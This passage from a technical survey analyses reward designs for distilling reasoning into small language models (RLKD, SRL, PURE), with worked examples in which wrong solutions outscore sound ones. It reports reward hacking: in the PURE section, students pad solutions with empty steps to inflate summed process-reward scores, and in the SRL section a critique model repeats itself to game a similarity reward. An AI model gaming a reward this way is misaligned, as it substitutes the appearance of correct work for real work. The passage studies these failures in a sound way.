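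The reward therefore depends on two 7-billion-parameter models, both of which can make mistakes. The converter was trained on R1's writing but is applied to the student's. If a student writes down a result with no derivation, the converter might supply a sensible plan that the student did not use. The markers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made a similar mistake when they credited answers for things that were not in them.

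### How the score adds up

The algorithm compares the student's steps with the teacher's pair by pair, in order. It stops at the first pair whose plans don't match, and the student keeps the points earned so far.

| Plan | Question | Answer | Points for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Matches | 1 |
| Matches | Matches | Differs | 0.5 |
| Matches | Differs | Matches | 0.5 |
| Matches | Differs | Differs | 0.25 |
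| Differs | Not compared | Not compared | 0, and scoring stops |

Suppose the teacher counts the sets of pencils, finds their cost and subtracts it from $10. The student writes four solutions. The first takes the same three steps and earns 3 points. The second stops after finding the cost, gives $8 as the answer and earns 2. The third finds that one pencil costs two thirds of a dollar, multiplies by twelve and correctly reaches $2, but it earns 0 because its first plan differs from the teacher's. The fourth, the lucky solution "12 − 10 = 2", also earns 0.

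If a correct final answer adds one point, the totals are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the GRPO advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The sound solution that starts from the price of a pencil gets the same total as the one that subtracts dollars from pencils, and both totals are lower than that of the unfinished solution with the wrong answer.

The comparison also depends on where the converter divides the steps. If it splits the student's first step in two, the student's second step no longer lines up with the teacher's, and scoring may stop there even though the reasoning is identical.

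Xu and colleagues trained with a reward that had four components, including the structure score and the answer check, weighted 3:3:2:2. They chose this ratio based on results on AIME 2024, which is also one of their main tests, so their scores on that test may be slightly inflated.

### A sound solution against a faithful one

One of the examples that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o shows how the score can rank a wrong solution above a right one. A cubic x³ + ax² + bx + c has three real roots. The second root exceeds the first by λ > 0, and the third is greater than the midpoint of the first two. The problem is to find the largest possible value of (2a³ + 27c − 9ab)/λ³.

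The six-step reference solution uses t for the midpoint and t + s for the third root, then sets k = s/λ. Students A and B are hypothetical, and their points in the table follow from the published algorithm, not from training.

| Step | Sub-question | Reference answer | B's answer | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are a, b and c in terms of t, s and λ? | Three formulas | The same | 1 | 1 |
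| 2 | What does the expression become in terms of k? | −2k³ + (9/2)k | −2k³ + (3/2)k | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Where is its critical point? | k = √3/2 | k = 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | What is its value there? | 3√3/2 | 1/2 | – | 0.5 |
| 5 | Is s positive there? | Yes | Yes | – | 1 |
| 6 | What is the maximum? | 3√3/2 | 1/2 | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 4 |

Student A matches the first two steps and then avoids calculus. It rewrites the expression as

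−2k³ + (9/2)k = 3√3/2 − 2(k − √3/2)²(k + √3)

Since k is positive, the subtracted part is never negative, so the maximum is 3√3/2, reached at k = √3/2. This proof is complete, but its third plan differs from the reference, so scoring stops at 2. Student B makes one error in step 2 that leads to a wrong final answer, but it scores 4 because its plans and questions all match the reference.

If a correct answer adds one point, B beats A by 4 to 3. Dividing the structure score by the number of steps reverses the order, giving A 1.33 and B 0.67. This division matters more than the exact weights. B wins without it unless the answer check has more than twice the weight of the structure score, which is impossible with any two numbers from 3:3:2:2. After the division, A wins unless the structure score has more than three times the weight of the answer check.

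The published algorithm returns the plain sum. Xu and colleagues' training plot also suggests that they did not divide the sum by the number of steps, because the axis for the structure score runs up to 1.5 and a divided score could not exceed 1. This isn't conclusive, since the plotted values might already include a weight.

B's score also depends on how strictly the judge compares texts. In the reference solution, the third plan contains the formula from step 2, which B got wrong. A strict judge could therefore treat B's third plan as different and stop B at 1.5 points. A lenient judge would give B all 4 points, but might also accept plans that differ in important ways.

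If the plotted score is a plain sum, students usually matched only the first step or two. Suppose each plan has a 60% chance of matching if all the earlier ones matched, and every question and answer is right. A six-step solution then averages about 1.4 points, and the algorithm compares the sixth step only 8% of the time. The student would mostly learn how to begin a solution, and an unjustified step near the end would rarely affect the reward.

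Xu and colleagues argue from RLKD's design, without testing it, that comparing the steps in order and stopping at the first mismatch help avoid reward hacking. Stopping early does prevent one obvious exploit, adding many plausible steps so that some will match. But a student that matches every plan and question in the cubic problem while getting every answer wrong still earns 3 points, the same as A's total with the correct answer included. Some points are also easy to get, since step 6 only repeats the result of step 4.

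RLKD's training plots cover about 100 steps, and accuracy rose along with the structure score. Overoptimisation took longer than that to appear in Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments, so a longer RLKD run would be a better test for it, especially if someone also graded the soundness of the solutions.

### How much RLKD improved the students

In the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with PPO, GRPO and RLKD on the same 3,200 mathematics problems. DeepSeek had already trained this student on R1's traces. The pass@1 figures below are averages over 64 runs for AIME 2024, eight for GPQA Diamond and four for MATH-500.

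| Test (%) | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | RLKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@8 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 95.1 |

RLKD comes first in every row, which is better evidence than any single gap, but the gaps are small. On AIME 2024, its pass@1 was 4.2 points above GRPO's after four runs, equal to it after 16, 0.4 below it after 32 and 1.3 above it after 64. The pass@k gains on AIME are larger, but the test has only 30 questions, so RLKD leads by two questions at pass@16 and one at pass@64.

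Xu and colleagues regard pass@k as the more important measure, because a student that has learned to choose among several paths should succeed more often when given several attempts. However, pass@k also rises when a student's guesses become more varied. GPQA Diamond gives four options per question, so random guessing would give at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 90% of questions, a higher score than any model's in the table. The 3-point gain in pass@1 on GPQA is more persuasive, because guessing cannot explain it and the RL training data contained only mathematics.

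Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, using RLKD without SFT. They compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained from the same base model using SFT and then GRPO.

| Test (pass@1, %) | Base model | Instruct | RLKD without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.5 | 30.1 | 32.7 |
| MATH-500 | 56.2 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

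RLKD scores higher than the Instruct model on AIME and GPQA but 7.6 points lower on MATH-500. Xu and colleagues point out that the Instruct model's SFT data included the training set that accompanies MATH-500. This explanation is reasonable, since practice on very similar questions should help, but they did not test it, which they could have done by adding the same training set to RLKD's data.

The RLKD paper emphasises that RLKD used 3,200 examples, about 0.1% of the almost 3 million used for the Instruct model. The 3,200 excludes the 93,625 examples used to train the reward model. R1 also wrote the reference solutions, so RLKD had a very strong teacher.

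More importantly, the table doesn't include the base model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same 3,200 problems, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise from 10.3% to 21.0% came from the structure score and how much from the answer check. SFT on the teacher's traces also still scores much higher when there are enough traces. DeepSeek's student, which started from the same base model, reached 52.4% on AIME after SFT on 800,000 samples.

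All these tests score only final answers. Nobody graded whether the RLKD students' solutions were sound, so the results do not show whether matching the teacher's plans reduces false positives. No one else appears to have replicated the results.

### Diversity and unfamiliar questions

Two further tests address the claim that SFT makes students memorise paths. In the first, Xu and colleagues had models write 16 answers to each of 500 questions and used their converter to divide the answers into steps. For each step, they turned the 16 texts into vectors and calculated

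D = 1 / (average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector)

D is 1 when the vectors all point in the same direction, and 2 when their average similarity is 0.5. R1's reasoning steps were more diverse than those of the student distilled from it by SFT. During 100 training steps of RLKD, the student's reasoning steps became more diverse, moving towards R1's level.

This result is surprising for a reward that favours the teacher's most common path, and it counts against the worry that RLKD narrows the student's choices. But D measures differences in text, so a student that makes many different mistakes would also count as diverse. The two models' averages could match even if their sub-problems differed. A more direct test would collect the teacher's plans for one question and check whether the student uses the same plans about as often. Measuring D after ordinary GRPO would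 also help, because any kind of RL might have had this effect.

For the second test, Xu and colleagues selected the 3,200 training problems least similar to the test questions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with SFT and another with RLKD, using 32 problems at each step. RLKD's pass@k scores on AIME and GPQA kept improving, while the SFT copy's scores got worse.

The student declined under SFT, even though DeepSeek's students gained a lot from the same kind of data. A few thousand traces may be too few for this base model, though they were enough for Li and colleagues' much larger, instruction-tuned one. SFT also trained the student on R1's text, while RLKD trained it on its own text. This on-policy training might explain the whole difference between SFT and RLKD, and a GRPO run on the same problems would have helped separate its effect from that of the structure score.

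### Routes the student cannot finish

A good plan for the teacher may be a bad one for the student, and even a perfect judge of plans would not fix this. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) gives a simple example.

A problem has two routes to a solution. The teacher usually takes route 1 but can finish either. The student usually takes route 2 and rarely succeeds on route 1.

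| | Teacher's choice | Teacher's success | Student's choice | Student's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 80% | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| Route 2 | 20% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The teacher solves the problem 94% of the time, and the student solves it 66% of the time (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66). If the student learned to choose routes exactly as the teacher does but got no better at completing them, its success rate would fall to 24% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24).

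| How often the student takes route 1 | Reverse KL for the choice (nats) | Student's success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.22 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 24% |

The proxy improves to a perfect score while the gold measure falls by almost two thirds. Xu, Su and colleagues also prove a general condition under which this happens. For each possible choice, let A be its score in on-policy distillation, and let Q be the student's chance of success after making that choice. If the student's choices shift slightly towards the teacher's, the reverse KL falls at a rate equal to the variance of A, and success changes at a rate equal to the covariance of A and Q. If the teacher tends to favour choices that go badly for the student, this covariance is negative, and moving closer to the teacher lowers the student's chance of success.

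Their example concerns on-policy distillation, but RLKD can create the same incentive. Suppose the teacher's trace follows route 1 in three steps. The student can match every plan and question and get the first two answers right, but it gets the last one right only 10% of the time. Its expected structure score on this route is 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.55, and the answer check adds 0.1, for a total of 2.65. On route 2 the structure score is zero and the answer check gives an average of 0.8. RLKD would reward route 1 more than three times as highly as route 2, even though route 1 fails nine times in ten. Dividing the structure score by three still leaves route 1 ahead, by 0.95 to 0.80, so the division that fixed the cubic example does not fix this one.

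The counterexample assumes that the student never gets better at route 1, but real training would also give it practice on that route. Copying the teacher's choices would be worthwhile only if the student's success on route 1 rose from 10% to above 62.5%. That might happen if the student is just unfamiliar with the route, but probably not if the route needs long calculations that a small model can't do reliably. Xu, Su and colleagues made up the probabilities, and say that the example does not show how common the problem is.

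Their experiments give some indirect evidence that it matters. They kept the token scores of on-policy distillation but changed their weights according to whether the student's answer was correct. Each token's weight is

g = σ(β z A / ν)

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, z is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, A is the token's score, ν is the median size of the scores in that answer, and β is a constant. They then rescale the weights so that the total size of the corrections stays the same.

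For example, suppose the student's answer is correct, but one of its tokens has a score of −2.3. If the median size of the scores is 0.001 and β is 0.001, the token's weight is 0.09, so the negative signal from the teacher has little effect. If the answer had been wrong, the weight would have been 0.91.

Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and by 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. Training answers stayed about the same length. The method roughly halved the share of corrections that conflicted with the outcome, but reducing that share further did not consistently help. This suggests that a teacher's corrections to a successful solution are often unhelpful but sometimes worth learning from. They may help when the student reached the correct answer through unsound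 reasoning.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern on four AIME 2025 questions, where the teacher's signal was more useful on the student's wrong attempts than on its correct ones. This is a very small sample, and the best teacher setup varied between tasks, but the result fits the idea that a student whose approach already works gains little from being pushed towards a different one.

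Choosing better references is one way to avoid unreachable routes. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes several corrections to a failed solution. In each one, it reflects on the error, keeps the usable beginning and continues from there. The method then uses the student's probabilities to select among the corrections, favouring solutions the student could plausibly have written. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) instead trains the teacher, before distillation starts, to reason in ways that suit the student. It improved students from the Qwen and Gemma families and preserved the teacher's ability, whereas a simpler way of aligning the teacher reduced it.

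Another option is a looser match. *MENTOR* (2025) trains small models to use tools such as a search engine, with a flexible reward based on the teacher's behaviour. It compares this with a "rigid" baseline that rewards the student for strictly following the teacher's sequence of actions. RLKD is less rigid than that baseline because the student's plan can match the teacher's in different words, but it still requires the teacher's order.

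### Measuring the structure of a trace

RLKD measures structure only by comparing a trace with one reference solution. Other ways of describing a trace, some of which need no reference, could help test what a student has learned.

*Reasoning Scaffolding* (2025) labels each step by its function, such as analysis, contrast, example or conclusion. These labels apply to any problem, so two students could approach a problem differently and still have the same sequence of labels. The labels also give little indication of whether the reasoning is good. One printed sequence has "Conclusion and Summary" more than twenty times in a row.

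*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the origin of a distilled model's sentences. After the model answers a test question, the researchers calculate the probability that the teacher and the original student each assign to every sentence in the same context. If the teacher's probability is much higher, the sentence probably reflects what the student learned from the teacher. Applying this method to RLKD could show whether the student learns the teacher's plans or mainly its phrasing.

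Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) go further and check the content of the reasoning. They had models solve logic puzzles on a grid, then used language models to turn each reasoning trace into a graph. Each node is a claim, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9", and the links show which claims follow from which. A program given the rules and the solution checks every claim it can. A trace can therefore take any route to the solution, as long as its claims are true.

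They also measure how much of the reasoning leads to the solution. Imagine starting with equal weight on every claim that has no premises, and passing the weight along the links until it reaches the end. Let H be the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is high when the weight spreads over many claims. If the trace has V claims and the solution needs at least C of them, the efficiency of the trace is

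η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. If the weight spreads evenly over all 100, η is 0. If it spreads evenly over 30, η is about 0.52, and if it spreads evenly over 10, η is 1.

On a puzzle called Tents, efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05) and a moderate correlation with the share of true claims (0.33). Traces that failed to solve the puzzle were less than half as efficient as successful ones. Longer traces mostly contained more checking. These findings support looking at structure, since length alone would not have distinguished focused reasoning from scattered reasoning.

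Berdoz and colleagues suggest that a measure like η could eventually serve as an extra reward, but warn that people or models might game it. The conversion into graphs would need to improve first. They checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand and found 75.5% completely correct, counting even one missing premise as an error. The average efficiency hardly changed when they used different models for the extraction, so these errors may matter little for comparing models. The errors could matter more in RL, where a student can learn to exploit any error that reliably raises its score.

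The formula also favours leaving out dead ends and unused claims, because both spread the weight more widely. A student rewarded for efficiency might therefore stop writing down the exploration it needs to solve harder problems. Li and colleagues' students could not solve such problems without it.

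## Supervised Reinforcement Learning: a reward for matching the teacher's next step

Under RLKD, a student that starts differently from the teacher earns nothing for its later steps. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (SRL) instead gives the student the first part of the teacher's solution and scores only the next step. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) designed it for problems too hard for a small model to learn from SFT or an answer check.

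### One solution, several exercises

SRL turns an expert solution with N steps into N − 1 exercises. Exercise k contains the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, and the student has to write step k. The student first writes free-form reasoning of any length, then writes the step. The reward depends only on the step.

The pencil solution has three steps, so it gives two exercises. In the first, the student sees only the problem and has to work out that twelve pencils make four sets. In the second, the student is also told about the four sets and has to find their cost. No exercise covers the last step, which gives the change, so SRL on its own never checks the final answer.

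The score for a step is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the student's step and the expert's, and M is the total length of the passages they share. To find these passages, Python's difflib library takes the longest stretch of text that occurs in both, then searches for more on either side of it. Identical steps score 1, and steps with nothing in common score 0. A response in the wrong format gets −1. Deng and colleagues trained on these scores using GRPO, with eight attempts per exercise and no KL penalty.

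When the reward checks the final answer, GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) confirms this on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO left two students' benchmark scores unchanged, and SFT lowered most of those scores.

Under SRL, eight wrong attempts at a step usually differ in how closely they match the expert's step, so GRPO can favour the closest. Because the student is given the expert's earlier steps, it can practise the fifth step of a hard problem even if it would never reach that step by itself.

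### Right wording, wrong number

Suppose the expert's step is "x = 3 + 4 = 7", which has 13 characters including spaces. If difflib compares the texts character by character, it gives the following scores.

| Student's step | Correct? | Shared characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes | 13 | 1.00 |
| x = 3 + 4 = 8 | No | 12 | 0.92 |
| x = 3 + 4 = | Unfinished | 11 | 0.92 |
| x is 7 | Yes | 4 | 0.42 |
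| The expert's step plus 26 characters of explanation | Yes | 13 | 0.50 |

The wrong step scores 2 × 12/26 = 0.92. The correct "x is 7" shares only "x" and "7" with the expert's step, each with an adjacent space, and scores 2 × 4/19 = 0.42. In a group of just these two attempts, GRPO would give the wrong one an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Correcting the arithmetic would add only 0.08 to the wrong step's score, and a student could gain much more by learning the teacher's notation and stock phrases. The last row shows that the formula discourages both padding and justifying a step more fully than the teacher did.

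Deng and colleagues did not measure how often high-scoring steps were wrong, but *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to use websites, describes this problem. Text similarity can reward an agent for clicking the element next to the right one, or for opening a nearly identical address with the wrong date. Because the similarity reward provides a signal even on problems the student can't solve, GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring attempt even when every attempt is wrong.

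*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that rewarding similar text worked less well in code repair than rewarding similar meaning. Setting text-similarity scores below 0.5 to zero helped, because low scores were unreliable. In the example above, however, this cut-off would remove the reward for "x is 7" and keep the one for the wrong sum. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) also found that rewarding words shared with a larger model's reasoning was less effective than rewarding paths through a graph of known facts.

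SRL limits the damage partly by starting each exercise from the expert's steps, whatever the student wrote before. A wrong step with a high score therefore does not carry over into the next exercise, and the student cannot build up a long loop across steps the way students did in on-policy distillation. But the student also never practises recovering from its own mistakes, which is the weakness Song and Zheng describe in SFT.

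The formula also counts each character at most once, so repeating a phrase lowers the score. Other similarity measures lack this protection. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques learned to produce too many when the reward measured how much of a human critique it covered. A reward that also penalised unmatched critiques failed later in training, when the model began repeating the same critique. The similarity reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

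An exact copy still scores higher than a nearly exact one. If seven of eight attempts end in "= 8" and one correctly ends in "= 7", the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. But SRL discards exercises on which the eight scores vary too little. The standard deviation here is only 0.025, so the student learns from the correct digit only if the threshold is lower than that.

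Finally, Deng and colleagues' method allows ordinary RL on final answers after SRL. A student that has learned to write well-worded but wrong steps then loses reward whenever those steps lead to a wrong answer. This correction works only on problems that the student sometimes solves, and it does not catch false positives.

### Matching meaning instead of text

A more direct remedy is to compare what the steps mean. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a similar formula, but it first reduces each solution to a list of symbolic milestones and then counts how many the student reaches in the teacher's order. If the milestone in the example is the value of x, "x is 7" matches fully and "x = 3 + 4 = 8" does not match at all.

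*ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools and talk to customers. The student proposes four actions, and the reward for each depends on whether it means the same as one of three actions sampled from the teacher. For instance, "Basic-economy tickets cannot be changed" matches "Changes are not permitted for basic-economy tickets". The student then carries out its highest-scoring action and continues from there, so it trains on situations produced by its own actions rather than the teacher's. Average scores on four benchmarks outside the training data rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points.

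The stricter match brings back some of the sparsity that SRL was meant to avoid. If none of the four actions matches the teacher's and all are valid, they all score 0 and the student learns nothing from that situation. Text similarity still gives a signal there because wrong steps get partial credit. Liu and colleagues compromise by using GRPO only when at least one attempt is good enough, and otherwise training the student directly on the correct action. Their full method beat a version without these two features by 1.5 to 3.8 points on three tests. But removing only the direct training lowered scores by 1.0 to 5.9 points, so the results don't show how much the quality requirement contributed.

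### Results in competition mathematics

Deng and colleagues used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces and solutions from R1. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the solutions as numbered steps with titles. Each student started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they held out 60 questions to choose its best version.

They tested it on AMC23, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva Math. For the first three, they report both the average over 32 sampled answers per question and the score from a single answer, so the overall average combines seven scores. The middle column below averages only the three 32-sample scores, which are less noisy.

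| Training | Three 32-sample scores (%) | All seven scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| GRPO with an answer check | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| R³ | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 23.5 | 25.9 |
| SRL | 23.9 | 27.6 |
| SRL, then GRPO with an answer check | 24.7 | 28.3 |

R³, an earlier method, starts the student near the end of an expert solution and gradually moves the starting point back toward the beginning. It rewards only the final answer.

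SRL's lead is less certain than its overall average suggests. The reported average is 27.6, but the seven scores printed for SRL average 26.9. The averages in the other rows are correct. SRL's single-answer score on AMC23 may be a misprint, since 55.0 instead of the printed 50.0 would explain the difference. If 26.9 is right, SRL beats R³ by 0.3 points and whole-solution similarity by 1.0. On the 32-sample scores, it beats whole-solution similarity and the answer check by only about 0.4. SRL's small lead fits the argument for scoring individual steps, but the evidence is weak. Combining SRL with an answer check gives a clearer lead.

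SFT on R1's solutions lowered the student's average by about eight points, a much larger change than any of these gains. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that training on tidy final explanations made a student worse. SRL used solutions from the same dataset without this harm. Short, polished solutions may be poor texts to imitate but still useful targets for SRL, because it lets the student work out each step in its own words first.

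SRL also needed to discard exercises with little variation in score. Without this filter, it averaged 24.7%, almost the same as the untrained model. Deng and colleagues improved the results further by telling the student the title of the next step. The student then no longer has to choose what to do next, which is the skill RLKD tries to teach. Instead, it learns mainly how to carry out the teacher's plan.

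With a 3-billion-parameter student, SRL followed by an answer check averaged 19.5%, compared with 17.7% for the answer check alone and 16.4% before training.

The SRL student's solutions were about as long as the original model's, so the gains did not come from writing more. Deng and colleagues also describe more planning and self-checking, but one of their examples shows why the content of such checks should be graded. Asked which constellation does not lie along the Milky Way, the student correctly chose Leo. It then "double-checked" by wrongly placing Perseus in the galaxy's Perseus Arm and Scorpius in its Sagittarius Arm. Astronomers named these arms after the direction in which we see them, but the bright stars of both constellations are much closer to us than the arms are.

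### Commands in software engineering

Text similarity is better suited to computer commands, where small differences in wording are less common and often matter. Deng and colleagues took 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix software problems and split them into 134,000 exercises. They scored only the command the student would run, not its explanation.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the 7-billion-parameter student fixed 14.8% of problems when told which files to edit, compared with 5.8% before training. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, up from 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, a model trained by SFT from the same starting point, fixed 8.4% when told which files to edit and 4.2% when it had to find them.

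SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have learned from different examples than the SRL model, though Deng and colleagues call this a fair comparison of SRL with SFT. SFT on the same 5,000 attempts would show how much of the improvement came from SRL rather than the data. The improvement over the original model is still substantial, and much larger than in mathematics.

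Similarity is a risky measure even for commands, because a command that deletes the wrong file may differ from the right one by a single character.

### Restoring missing and shuffled steps

*BRIDGE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the student on incomplete teacher solutions, but to teach how the steps fit together. It shuffles the steps of each solution and, in about 70% of cases, removes at least one. For the pencil problem, the student might see the change first and the number of sets second, with the cost missing. The student learns by SFT to write out the full solution in order.

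Two stages of GRPO follow. In the first, the student fills in missing steps and gets a bonus for brevity only if the answer is correct. In the second, it receives the teacher's full solution to a problem it had failed and has to write a shorter one.

On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, BRIDGE improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64.90% to 76.19% while using 27.4% fewer tokens. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's solutions reached 71.50% but made answers much longer. Most of BRIDGE's gain came from the first stage, which reached 74.68% by itself and gave shorter answers than the full method. This is good evidence that restoring a solution can teach a small model more than copying one. BRIDGE did less well with a Llama model, reaching 42.46%, compared with 50.49% for a method that combines RL and SFT.

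The pressure to be brief led the Qwen student to leave out conditions of the problem, as it did in 45% of its remaining errors. When asked how many good oranges were in a basket of 25, it subtracted the five unripe ones and the two sour ones but not the bad one.

### Whether the teacher's step helps the student

SRL and BRIDGE both assume that a student benefits from reproducing the teacher's steps. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) test a version of this assumption by measuring how a step changes the student's chance of success.

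Let V(h) be the probability that the student reaches the correct final answer if it continues from the text h. Suppose the student has written h and its next step is s, while the teacher would write t. He and Li define two advantages:

- for the student's step, A = V(h + s) − V(h)
- for the teacher's replacement, A_TR = V(h + t) − V(h)

The student writes everything after the step, whether the step is its own or the teacher's. If it succeeds in 64 of 128 continuations from h, 68 of 128 after its own step and 80 of 128 after the teacher's, then A is about 0.03 and A_TR is about 0.13.

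He and Li estimated these values for 30,000 steps in mathematics problems, using 11.52 million continuations. The student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was one with 4 billion.

| The student's original attempt | Average A | Average A_TR | Teacher's steps that lowered the chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | +0.032 | +0.007 | 41.2 |
| Failed | −0.021 | +0.064 | 26.0 |

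They conclude that a student should reinforce its own steps when it succeeds and learn from the teacher when it fails. The figures for the student's own steps support this less than they appear to, because sorting attempts by outcome would produce the same pattern in any student. Suppose a student chooses equally often between a step that leads to success 80% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 60%, so the steps have advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. Successful attempts contain the better step twice as often as the worse one, so the average advantage in those attempts is +0.07. Failed attempts contain the worse step three times as often as the better one, so the average there is −0.10.

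The teacher's figures do not have this problem, because the teacher's step played no part in the original outcome. Replacing a step with the teacher's hardly helped in successful attempts, perhaps because there was little room to improve, but raised the chance of success by about six percentage points in failed ones. The last column is less reliable because, with 128 continuations from each point, the standard error of a single advantage can reach 0.06, so He and Li will have given some steps the wrong sign.

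How closely a student's step resembled the teacher's writing was a poor guide to its usefulness. The average probability the teacher assigned to the words in a step correlated only weakly with A, at −0.10 in successful attempts and +0.09 in failed ones. SRL measures shared text rather than probability, so its scores might do better, but these results give little reason to expect that.

The student's own probabilities were more informative. He and Li measured how much a step raised the probability the student gave to the reference answer. This increase had a correlation of 0.25 with A in successful attempts and 0.21 in failed ones.

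Their training method reinforces the student's steps in correct answers and uses the teacher's token scores in wrong ones. It averaged 59.4% on eight benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for the best of nine other methods. The average fell to 50.0% without the teacher's scores on wrong answers, and to 55.2% without the reinforcement of correct ones. These results fit the earlier evidence that corrections to a solution that is already correct are often unhelpful.

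With a weaker 4-billion-parameter teacher, the average gain from replacing a step in a failed attempt was 0.022 instead of 0.064. The gain was also smaller on the hardest problems, where all five of the student's attempts had failed, than on problems of medium difficulty. SRL targets these hardest problems. He and Li caution that failed attempts on them may contain several errors, so fixing one step is often not enough. SRL avoids this by giving the student all the earlier steps.

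A direct test of SRL would measure V before and after each step of the expert's solution, and again after a student's step that looks similar but is wrong. This would show whether the steps SRL rewards most are the ones that help. It would not show whether those steps are sound. V counts only correct final answers, so a miracle step could have a large advantage.

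## PURE: how models gamed summed step rewards

Unlike SRL, which can score a student's step only by comparing it with an expert's, a PRM needs no reference solution, so it can accept a valid approach that RLKD would have scored at zero. RL usually combines the PRM's step scores by adding them up, but student models have found several ways to raise the total without solving the problem.

*PURE*, a 2025 method, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum of step scores. It trained models without a teacher, so it is not distillation, but distillation with a process reward model (PRM) also requires combining step scores.

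### Padding for points

Gao, Xu and colleagues described an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, rewarding it for a correct answer and for the sum of its step scores. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% in one pass through the data. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy instead rose to 30.6%.

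One solution shows how the student gained reward by adding steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", then continued with single words and an emoji. The PRM scored the opening steps above 0.9 and the last ones between 0.12 and 0.20. Those low scores were reasonable, but they were still positive, so every extra step raised the total. The solution earned 146.42 in all, whereas a correct answer was worth 5 in the team's main experiments.

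The team's labelling method may explain why empty steps scored so well. The team counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. An empty step such as "Understand pattern" doesn't stop a continuation from reaching that answer, so it counts as correct on any problem that the model writing the continuations can solve.

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.98 and 0.20 become 0 and −0.7, so an extra step can never raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's, and leaves the final step to the answer check. If the scores before the final step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, since nothing is subtracted from the last score. The rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's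 score, and inserting more steps after the first would not change that total.

With both fixes, the student reached 31.4%, less than a point above training with the answer check alone. Across the six models tested, combining the step scores with the answer check beat the answer check alone by less than a point on five and scored 0.4 points lower on the other. The fixes stopped the step scores from doing harm, but the scores then added little. Later work uses shaping and gating to try to get more from the step scores while keeping them subordinate to the answer check.

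The team also tried normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done with GRPO. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five, so normalising only delayed the collapse.

### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) introduced PURE in *Stop Summation*, which starts from a mismatch in how people combine PRM step scores. To choose among finished solutions, they often rank each one by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a solution, but in RL they add the scores up.

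The *return* of a step is the reward that training credits to it. In the summed form, step t of an n-step solution gets the scores of that step and all later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

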